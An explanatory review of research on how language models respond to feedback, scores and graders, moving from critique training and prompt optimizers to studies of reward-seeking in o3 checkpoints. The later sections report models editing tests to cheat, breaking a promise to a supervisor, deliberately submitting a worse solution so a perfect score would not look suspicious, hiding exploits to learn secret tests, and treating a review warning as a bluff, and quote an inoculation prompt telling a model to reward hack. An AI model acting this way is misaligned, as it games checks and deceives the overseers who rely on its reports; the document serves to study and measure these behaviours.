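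Relevant critiques beat the generic sentence by only two of the 40 questions on AMC 2023 and little more than one of the 30 on AIME 2024. Results varied little between training runs, but every run was tested on the same questions, which may have happened to favor relevant critiques. The harm from unrelated critiques on AMC 2023 is harder to dismiss, because the model answered over five fewer questions correctly than it did with relevant critiques and scored below the 22.5% it had reached before training.

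Relevant critiques may also help by supplying part of the solution. In one example, the student has to find the mass of some nitride ions from the number of electrons in them. The critique corrects the number of electrons per ion and works through the rest of the calculation to the final answer, without pointing out the student's other mistake, a multiplication that is off by a factor of ten. All three groups trained on the same corrected answers, so the advantage of relevant critiques didn't come from solutions that the other groups lacked. But the experiment can't separate the benefit of diagnosing an error from the benefit of working through the correction.

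In a larger experiment, the researchers removed the critiques altogether and reported a relative drop in accuracy of 114% on AMC 2023. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100%, but the figure would fit a fall from 37.5% to 17.5%, or from 15 correct answers to seven, if they divided the difference by the lower number instead of the higher one.

### Failing with near-ideal feedback

These results show that critiques affect what a model learns in training. In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use feedback they read while solving a problem. When a model got a question wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained which step had failed and how to fix it. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full worked solution, but a filter hid the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The tested model then tried again, for up to ten rounds, seeing all its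 earlier attempts and the feedback on them.

Llama-4-Maverick did much better with detailed feedback than when it was told only "The answer is wrong!" It reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, a gain of 26.7 points, and 96.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a gain of 10.6 points.

But all five models tested levelled off below their target, the accuracy they would have reached by using all the sound feedback. The best models ended 15% to 25% short on AIME and 3% to 8% short on GPQA. When the task was to multiply five-digit numbers under unfamiliar rules, no model got more than 20% right after ten rounds, although the target was also lower there because the feedback was worse.

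The shortfall on GPQA is odd, because each question has only four options. A model could ignore the explanations and still be right by the fourth attempt if it never repeated an option. But on multiple-choice questions, the models often kept returning to the same one or two options. To prevent this, the researchers had two Llama models write 25 answers in each round and discarded any that had already proved wrong. This raised accuracy, but not to the target.

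Another model, o4-mini, classified the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds on four of the tasks. It attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the task and version, to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini on 96% of a sample.

The researchers also asked the models whether they understood the feedback and whether they would change their view of the problem. The models answered yes to each question more than 95% of the time, but then repeated their mistakes. A model's claim to understand a critique is therefore poor evidence that the model will act on it.

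Several explanations for the failures did not hold up:

- **Familiarity:** models were no more resistant on questions about well-known people and things, as measured by Wikipedia page views.
- **Length of reasoning:** problems that needed more steps produced little or no extra resistance.
- **Stubborn questions:** different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions themselves can't be the whole explanation.

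In the published version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues report that models resist correction on answers they are confident about, although an early version listed overconfidence among the explanations it had ruled out. They measured confidence by sampling 50 answers to the same prompt and checking how much the answers varied. Feedback corrected almost none of the model's errors when nearly all the answers agreed, but about 40% to 80% of them when the answers varied widely. This is only a correlation, and a problem that draws the same wrong answer 50 times may be harder in other ways too.

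### What users' complaints can fix

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) report a more encouraging result in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took 1,000 examples of critical feedback from real conversations and had models revise the criticized responses with or without the feedback. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the issues with the feedback and 70% without it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, resolved 53% with it and 26% without it.

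The small model gained more percentage points, but it also had more left to fix. As a share of the issues each model had failed to resolve alone, the net gain from feedback was about 63% for the large model (19 of 30 points) and 36% for the small one (27 of 74). By this measure, which Jiang and colleagues also use to calculate improvement, the large model made better use of the feedback.

Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had resolved the issue. On the real conversations, its judgments agreed only weakly with human checks (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers also planted errors in 2,000 responses, where checking was easier and the kappa was 0.81. On these responses, feedback raised the resolution rate from 86.3% to 95.6% for the large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the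 small one. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size in real conversations.

These findings are compatible with feedback friction. Jiang and colleagues kept giving feedback on problems that a model had already failed, and counted only a correct final answer as success. Users often complain about something that the model can easily change. One planted error, for instance, removed a condition from a command for deleting inactive accounts, so that it deleted every account. A model that overlooks the missing condition can restore it once someone points it out. A model told which step of an AIME solution is wrong, however, still has to redo a hard step.

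Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that a judge may not reward a model for acting on feedback. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare the two revisions of each response without showing it the feedback. In the real conversations where only the revision written with feedback had resolved the issue, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. If developers used such preferences as a reward, they could train a model to ignore useful feedback.

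### Finding fault and giving advice

A model can't do much with a critique that contains no usable advice. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish *discrimination*, the ability to tell good work from bad, from *critiquing*, the ability to give feedback that leads to better work. They describe critiquing with two probabilities. One, $p_{cw}$, is the chance that a wrong solution becomes correct after revision, and the other, $p_{cc}$, is the chance that a correct solution stays correct. If a share $q_i$ of solutions is correct after $i$ rounds, the share after the next round is

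$$q_{i+1} = p_{cc}\,q_i + p_{cw}\,(1-q_i)$$

Over many rounds it approaches $p_{cw}/(1-p_{cc}+p_{cw})$.

Xie and colleagues simulate revision with a weak critic and a strong one. With the weak critic, a wrong solution becomes correct with probability $p_{cw}=0.15$, and a correct one stays correct with probability $p_{cc}=0.7$. With the strong critic, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.9. If 10% of solutions are correct at first, the weak critic raises this to 20.5% after one round and 33% after many. The strong critic raises it to 36% after one round and 75% after many. Discrimination helps differently, by picking out the best existing solutions.

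They then trained a critic for programming-contest problems in two stages, while the model that wrote the programs stayed fixed. In the first stage, the critic learned to imitate critiques written with access to test results. In the second, it trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward was whether the revised program passed the tests. The middle two columns below are calculated from the researchers' results, and F1 is a measure of accuracy that balances missed errors against false alarms:

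| Critic | Judging programs (F1) | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken | Programs correct after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.2 | 2.5% | 23% | 8.4% |
| After imitation | 68.6 | 3.8% | 38% | 8.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.1 | 5.1% | 11% | 11.8% |

Imitation made the critic a much better judge, but its critiques led to no more correct programs than before. They fixed more of the wrong programs and also broke more of the correct ones. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the critic's judging, but it made the critiques more useful, mainly by sparing programs that already worked. (Only about 8% of programs were correct at the start, so the breakage rates rest on few programs.)

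The critic learned from a score alone to give this better advice. The score suited this purpose because it measured the results of the advice. A reward for correct verdicts would not have favored usable suggestions.

Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *CriticGen*, tested which parts of a critique a model needs in order to revise well. Their model receives an answer and a criterion for judging it, then writes a score, a reason for the score, a suggestion and a rewritten answer. The researchers trained versions without some of these parts:

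| Version | Accuracy of scores (correlation) | Rewrites that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score, reason, suggestion and rewrite | 0.941 | 73.5% |
| No reason | 0.932 | 60.5% |
| No suggestion | 0.930 | 61.6% |
| Rewrite only | – | 62.4% |

Dropping either the reason or the suggestion barely changed the scores or the quality of the remaining part, but successful rewrites fell by 12 or 13 points in each case. Someone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the missing part was unimportant.

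The last row is surprising because a score with half a critique worked no better than having neither a score nor a critique. The reason and the suggestion seem to help only together. But the model wrote all of this text itself, so some of the benefit may come from the extra reasoning before the rewrite. GPT-5 also wrote the training examples and judged the rewrites, which may favour the version that imitates GPT-5's full procedure.

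### Prompt optimizers that learn from wrong feedback

Developers can also use written feedback to improve a prompt, the instructions that a model receives along with each task. A *prompt optimizer* tries a prompt on some examples, asks a language model what went wrong, and has it rewrite the prompt. Some researchers call this feedback a "textual gradient", by analogy with the gradient that determines which way an ordinary optimizer moves a model's weights.

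If textual feedback works like a gradient, feedback based on wrong answers should make the prompt worse. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested this by giving the optimizer false answer keys for science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic. Final accuracy did not fall significantly on any of the three. Leaving out the answer key significantly lowered accuracy only on the logic puzzles.

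They think the rewritten prompts help mostly by giving general instructions, such as to reason step by step or to avoid answering "unknown", and rarely include a lesson from any particular question. A false key can still lead to such instructions because it shows what form an answer should take. This would explain why a false key did no detectable harm here, while unrelated critiques harmed the student in Kapusuzoglu and colleagues' experiment. A prompt has room for only a few general lessons, whereas that student trained on each critique alongside a specific answer.

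The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. With 30 runs per condition, it had a 79% chance of detecting a large one. When the optimizer also checked new prompts on separate questions before accepting them, each condition had only five runs, and the chance of detecting a large effect was 12%.

Other work suggests that an optimizer responds to some kinds of content more than others. *STEVE* (2026) reports that one round of feedback on failed answers improved a prompt considerably, while feedback on correct answers sharply reduced accuracy. When the answers are correct, the optimizer has nothing to fix but rewrites the prompt anyway. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues, by contrast, found that their student model learned best from an even mix of correct and incorrect attempts, so feedback on correct work can help in some kinds of training.

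In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), the optimizer received a report on which examples its last edit had fixed or broken. With the report, about three examples per round changed between right and wrong, and about five did without it. The report apparently made the optimizer more conservative, but the experiment had only five runs per condition and gave no evidence that the report improved accuracy.

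### The same comment with and without a score

None of these experiments gives a model the same comment with and without a score, though such an experiment may exist elsewhere. Butler made that comparison with pupils and found that they largely ignored suggestions that came with a grade. Du and colleagues came close to testing this in models, but they had no version that removed only the score. *MoMHa* (2026) describes a test that added text to a score. On a text-classification task, an optimizer given only scores reached 41.0% accuracy, one also given written summaries reached 34.9%, and one given full records of each attempt reached 57.0%. The developers suspect that the summaries hid which step had failed. The result shows that a comment can make a score less useful, but not whether the reverse is true, which was Butler's question.

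A version of Butler's experiment for language models could work like this:

1. A model writes several hundred short pieces on different topics.
2. For each piece, the experimenter picks one of five suggestions at random. A program must be able to check whether the model has followed it, as with "cut the length by a fifth" or "open with a question".
3. The model revises the piece after receiving the suggestion, a score, both or neither. The suggestion is word for word the same whether or not a score comes with it.
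4. The program checks every revision for all five changes.

The main measure would be how much more often the model makes a change when the comment suggests it:

$$F = P(\text{change} \mid \text{suggested}) - P(\text{change} \mid \text{not suggested})$$

If a score makes the model respond less to the comment, $F$ will be lower when the model receives both than when it receives only the comment. Choosing suggestions at random avoids a weakness in Butler's design, where comments usually addressed whatever the child had done worst.

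The experimenter should also assign the scores at random. A model that reads "95 out of 100" may reasonably leave a piece alone, so the instructions should always ask for a revision, and the analysis should compare the effects of high and low scores. Another group could receive the comment with a meaningless number, such as a file number. If that lowers $F$ as much as a score does, the number is merely a distraction. If only a score lowers $F$, the model is responding to being graded.

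For tasks with a correct answer, the comments must not reveal it. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a critic that deletes any point that would reveal the answer. The paper also uses a generic comment as a control: "Your solution contains errors. Check the previous reasoning and redo it."

The experimenter would run the whole test before and after reinforcement learning. One copy of the model would train on scores it never sees, and another would train with scores and comments in its context. A third would train for just as long by imitating good revisions, in case further training of any kind changes how the model handles comments. The training reward should neither favour nor penalize the five changes. Otherwise, a model might stop following a suggestion simply because it had learned that the change lowers its reward.

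The experiment would need about 200 pieces in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in how often the model follows suggestions. Detecting a ten-point change in the gap between groups after training would take roughly 400 pieces, which a language model can revise in an afternoon.

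## A frontier model's checkpoints and what they believe the grader wants

A score can distract a model from a comment only if the model reads the score. But training on scores might change what a model aims at even if it never sees them. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, published the most direct test of this so far. They compared *checkpoints* of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which are copies saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. Later checkpoints deferred more to what they believed their grader rewarded.

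### Why reward need not become the goal

The mathematics of training doesn't guarantee this result. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, points out that reward in a policy-gradient update is only a multiplier that strengthens whatever the model was doing when the reward arrived. The formula doesn't make reward the model's goal, or even require the model to represent reward.

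Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processes that led to the action, such as spotting rubbish and reaching for it. Suppose the robot later works out that the button changes its weights. It could seize the button, but that would train it to press buttons, and less rubbish would reach the bin. A robot that has come to aim at clearing up rubbish therefore has no reason to seize the button.

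Turner argues, against a common objection, that training can select for high reward without producing a model that wants reward. Turner's analogy is that evolution selected for offspring, yet people mostly want other things. And if reward arrives exactly when rubbish reaches the bin, selection equally favours a robot that wants rubbish in the bin and one that wants reward.

Turner's claim concerns a *reward optimizer*, an agent that would reliably rather get the reward without finishing the task than finish the task without getting the reward. A note from 2023 limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection to the essay's general argument from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

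### How a model could learn to track its grader

Unlike Turner's robot, which starts with no concept of reward, a language model is trained on text about unit tests, graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. In a later note on the essay, Turner acknowledges missing this in 2022 and says that training may well reinforce thoughts about reward.

Suppose a coding model reasons in writing before it answers. It guesses that the hidden tests include an empty list, handles that case, and passes. The training update makes that guess more likely, along with everything else the model wrote. If such guesses help the model pass, it will guess about the tests more often.

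The next task might be in chemistry, where knowing about empty lists is useless but guessing what the grader checks still helps. Turner acknowledges this possibility in his essay. When training covers many kinds of tasks, each kind reinforces its own skills only occasionally, but all of them could reinforce thinking about reward.

As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tracks the grader behaves just like one that tries to help, so developers can't use scores or behaviour to tell which kind they have. The difference shows only when the model believes that the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

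### Two copies with opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is a much weaker condition than Turner's. A model that uses double quotation marks because it expects the grader to like them is reward-seeking, but it may still care about finishing the task. Evidence of reward-seeking therefore doesn't refute Turner. The definition also covers a model that pleases its grader only to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding further modification.

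The method works as follows:

1. The researchers pick a choice that has no right answer. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer for-loop.
2. A language model writes thousands of articles, memos and papers set in a world where OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership wants loops.
3. It writes another collection in which the preferences are the other way round.
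4. The researchers train one copy of the tested model on each collection, by ordinary next-word prediction.
5. Both copies get the same programming tasks, with no mention of anyone's preferences, and the researchers count how often each copy uses comprehensions.

Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents that describe what people and graders reward. The documents never show an AI model complying, because the copy might then simply imitate that model.

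If one copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the other 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that gave both parties equal weight would have a gap near zero. For most results the researchers measure the gap in log-odds:

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here $p$ is how often the model uses a feature after learning that the grader prefers it and another party prefers the alternative, and $q$ is how often the model uses it after learning the reverse. A rise from 90% to 99% counts for more on this scale than a rise from 50% to 59%, so the scale can still show a large change in a habit that is already common.

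The documents describe two parties with opposite preferences because of a problem in early trials. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European law required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the law and switched to comprehensions. Similarly, a helpful model that learns only about the grader might assume that users share the grader's taste. If it also learns that users want the opposite, it can't please both.

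Besides the leadership, the researchers set the grader against developers who use AI coding tools and against a fictional European law. They repeated everything with two more style choices, quotation marks and how a program handles errors.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the party it had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, but less than the original model had, so the method still detected the direction of the change.

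### Why the beliefs aren't in the prompt

Putting the grader's preferences in the prompt would take far fewer resources, but a model might not believe them because they are false and often implausible. A capable model might also recognize the conflict as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants.

Højmark and colleagues ran the simpler version anyway. Both the early and late o3 checkpoints followed the stated grader, but the late one did not do so consistently more than the early one. When the conflict was in the developer's instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. When it was in the user's message, the gap against the leadership was 50 points for the early checkpoint and 48 for the late one, while the gap against users was 56 points for the early checkpoint and 69 for the late one.

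The researchers think the late checkpoint's extra reasoning about the test made the results less clear. Such results can be fragile, as tests of GPT-5.5, a newer model, show. With the conflict in the user's message, its two gaps were +19 and +40 points, but they became −9 and −5 after the researchers added one line that hinted at a hidden purpose.

The two methods still disagree. The researchers expected reward-seeking to rise, and they trust the method that showed a rise, partly because the late checkpoint did worse on an unrelated test of following instructions, which would shrink its gaps. Their explanation is plausible, but they rarely saw an o3 checkpoint openly recognize the test and choose against the grader, so the evidence doesn't settle it.

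### The gap over o3's training

The o3 checkpoints came from reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each of four checkpoints, covering every pair of parties, every style choice and both directions. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the gap in the grader's favour trended upward against all three other parties. Between the leadership, users and European law, it stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The table gives the estimated probability that the gap was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one:

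| Tasks | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding with a promise to a supervisor | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Multi-step programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 sets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The other ten sets place the code in a situation such as filing a compliance report or choosing settings for the model's successor. On these, 20 of the 30 comparisons had a probability above 0.95. The multi-step exercises, which come from a standard benchmark for AI coding tools, provided some of the weakest evidence. The researchers don't know why, but models may seek reward less in these exercises or be less likely to recall the documents.

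The probabilities near 1 also look more decisive than they are, because they account for chance in the models' answers but not in their training. The researchers trained each copy only once and used the same copies for all 14 sets of tasks, so an oddity in one copy could affect every row. In a check on a smaller model, five repeats of one setting differed by only four to six points, but the training documents for any two repeats overlapped by more than 80%. Fully independent repeats would probably vary more.

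Another explanation is that later checkpoints act more strongly on anything they have read. The flat comparisons between other parties don't completely rule this out. Suppose an early checkpoint has a gap of 0.5 in the grader's favour and a gap of zero between users and the leadership. If a later checkpoint acted twice as strongly on every document, the first gap would grow to 1.0 and the second would stay at zero.

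Later checkpoints more often mentioned what they had learned from the documents. Among the longest pieces of reasoning on the ten added sets, the share that did so rose from about 1% to 11%. When the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly, the average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each party. This check relies on very little data, because at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any of the ten sets qualified.

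On the four original sets of tasks, these mentions were almost always about the grader and hardly ever about users, the leadership or the law. A model that mentions its grader more often than its users already has part of the tendency the researchers set out to measure, so this finding counts only partly against their conclusion.

### A promise to a supervisor

Using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment, testing honesty instead. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

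They then gave the model a programming task that it could finish only with a certain file-editing tool. To get the necessary permissions, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The researchers measured how often it made the promise and broke it:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

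Changing the belief roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. In one example the researchers picked for illustration, the late checkpoint's reasoning noted that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure and that its work is usually graded on whether the tests pass. It then made the promise and used the tool anyway.

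The late checkpoint broke its promise almost this often before it trained on any documents, and believing that the grader rewarded finishing barely changed its behaviour. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, even though the documents had taught it that the leadership wanted the task finished.

On the early checkpoint, both collections lowered the rate well below its starting point. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest regardless of who wanted it to be. This makes each rate hard to interpret on its own. The gap between them is more informative because both collections covered the same theme.

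The gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one in a test where the model must either falsify a regulatory report or face bad consequences. These honesty experiments compared only the grader and the leadership, while the style experiments also set other parties against each other as a check.

The experiment measures deference to a grader. It doesn't test for the neglect of written comments that Butler found in schoolchildren, because the models got no comments on their work. A reward-seeking model might even follow comments closely if it thought they showed what the grader wanted.

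### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, supplied two models it had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests to earn the reward instead of solving the problem. Højmark and colleagues put both models through the same procedure.

Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised its average gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. This fits Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b adopted reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly.

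The documents never mentioned editing tests, and learning only to edit tests would not explain why the models changed how they build lists. Their greater sensitivity to the grader's coding preferences suggests that they had also learned something more general about satisfying graders.

The unmodified gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader by 33 points, so reward-seeking also occurs in a model the public uses. But the size of a single gap is less reliable than a change in it, because the documents about the grader may have been more convincing than the others.

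A critic might accept all this and still doubt that reward-seeking explains much of what models do in everyday use. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an online essay that cites the study, distinguishes flexible pursuit of reward from reflexes left by past rewards. The essayist finds that a model will readily agree that a user dislikes some habit, such as making work look more finished than it is, and then continue it. A model that adapted to please its judge should stop. One of the study's researchers replied that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants. The essayist agreed but still thought that many everyday problems look more like reflexes.

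Both can be true of the same model. Turner's account of reward would predict reflexes. The contrastive test detects only flexible pursuit, because it changes the grader's supposed preferences to ones that training was not especially likely to have rewarded.

### Reasoning about graders

Models also reason about their graders in what they write before answering. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the same stretch of o3's training in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario a model has been given. A board game player does something similar when choosing a move because of what the host will think of it.

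Metagaming increased over the training run in tests of both ability and alignment. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In these tests, the share of samples in which the model explicitly said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stretch of training included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning can't explain the whole increase, since metagaming also rose in one test where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

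Over the same period, the researchers saw very little successful cheating in o3's training environments. So a model may come to defer to its grader even when its developers see few signs that the score has stopped measuring good work.

A model can think about its grader and then disregard it, so metagaming isn't itself reward-seeking. Metagaming also doesn't show what drives a particular action. The model's reasoning was often so long and contradictory that Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't tell whether the model thought it was in training or in a test.

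OpenAI later gave o3 safety training, with mixed results. The table compares the last checkpoint before that training with the o3 that OpenAI released, as percentages of samples:

| Test | Metagaming, before | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, before | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on an impossible coding task | 62.1 | 58.3 | – | – |
| Temptation to falsify a log | 54.9 | 2.7 | 95.2 | 0.7 |
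| Temptation to underperform on purpose | 23.5 | 54.5 | 1.7 | 10.8 |

In the log test, both the bad behaviour and the reasoning about oversight almost disappeared. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to be honest for the right reasons or learned to stop writing such thoughts down. Højmark and colleagues didn't try their document method on o3 after safety training, so it is unclear how much of the deference they measured reached users.

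A simpler experiment suggests that safety training removed or hid some of it. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes prompts in which a hint about the reward conflicts with the direct instruction. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. It sometimes did so even when the prompt warned that people would review its reasoning if it exploited the hint. In one case it treated the warning as a bluff.

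Explicit metagaming seems rare in real use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, its coding tool, and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses. These figures exclude any metagaming that the models didn't write down.

Højmark and colleagues summarize related evidence from inside the models, reported in three of Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which are reports that developers publish alongside new models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

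Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit, and that this difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is stronger evidence than reasoning alone because it shows that the representation affected what the model did.

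Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), cautions that the Opus and Fable findings concern awareness of graders and don't measure reward-seeking directly.

Recent evidence also comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and is separate from the companies that build them. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. Using its standard setup, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated.

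### Good character before reinforcement learning

Developers might hope to prevent all this by giving a model good values before training it on scores. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b. They taught it a short constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation, then trained it in coding environments that rewarded cheating.

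Training raised the original model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible coding tasks from 3% to 38%. Models that had learned the constitution also started to cheat after the same training, and rewarding them for following the constitution during that training didn't reduce the cheating. The constitution still had some effect on written tasks unlike the ones in training, where these models cheated less than the original model.

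The rules also affected how models justified breaking them. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded harmful answers to requests disguised as mathematics problems. Models with a constitution preceded 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. One of them reasoned that a shiv is "just a small weapon".

### Asking for what the grader rewards

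*Inoculation prompting* narrows the gap between what a prompt asks for and what the grader rewards by changing the prompt rather than fixing the flawed grader.

Suppose a grader accepts any program that exits before a test can fail. In ordinary training, the prompt asks for a working function, so a model that cheats is rewarded for disobeying the prompt, and the update makes it more likely to cheat in response to honest requests. With inoculation prompting, the trainer adds an instruction to cheat during training and removes it afterward. The model is then following the prompt when it cheats, and the update makes it more likely to cheat when told to.

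*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) includes one such prompt, "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity", with the explanation that this will help developers find weak spots. Feedback-conditional policies similarly make bad answers safe to train on.

The method can work very well. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated in nearly 100% of cases while the instruction was present and almost never once it was removed. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained another model to imitate only cheating solutions. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so the content of the instruction mattered.

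The main finding of *Shallow Beliefs*, by Khursheed and colleagues, is that training a model beforehand on documents that present cheating as acceptable doesn't stop learned cheating from leading to wider misbehaviour. The explanation that cheating is acceptable apparently has to be in the prompt. This result is also a reason for some caution about using documents to instil beliefs, although they clearly changed behaviour in the o3 experiments.

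Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as only a partial remedy that can still lead to unwanted behaviour in new situations. They didn't test whether it reduces the gap in the grader's favour. In theory it should remove one cause of the gap, because the model no longer has to go against the user to score well. But paying attention to what the grader rewards would still help the model's score.

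*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a related approach and labels the kind of evaluation the model faces. A model could then learn how a weak grader's standards differ from a strict one's, and developers could ask for the behaviour that suits strict oversight. The experiments so far are small, and the method deliberately makes behaviour depend on how the model expects to be judged, which is close to the tendency the contrastive test is meant to detect.

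Inoculation prompting has another drawback when the training signal is a score. If a model cheats successfully on nearly every attempt, as in *Countdown-Code*, nearly every attempt gets the same score. With the usual baseline, the model then learns almost nothing from the update about solving the task honestly.
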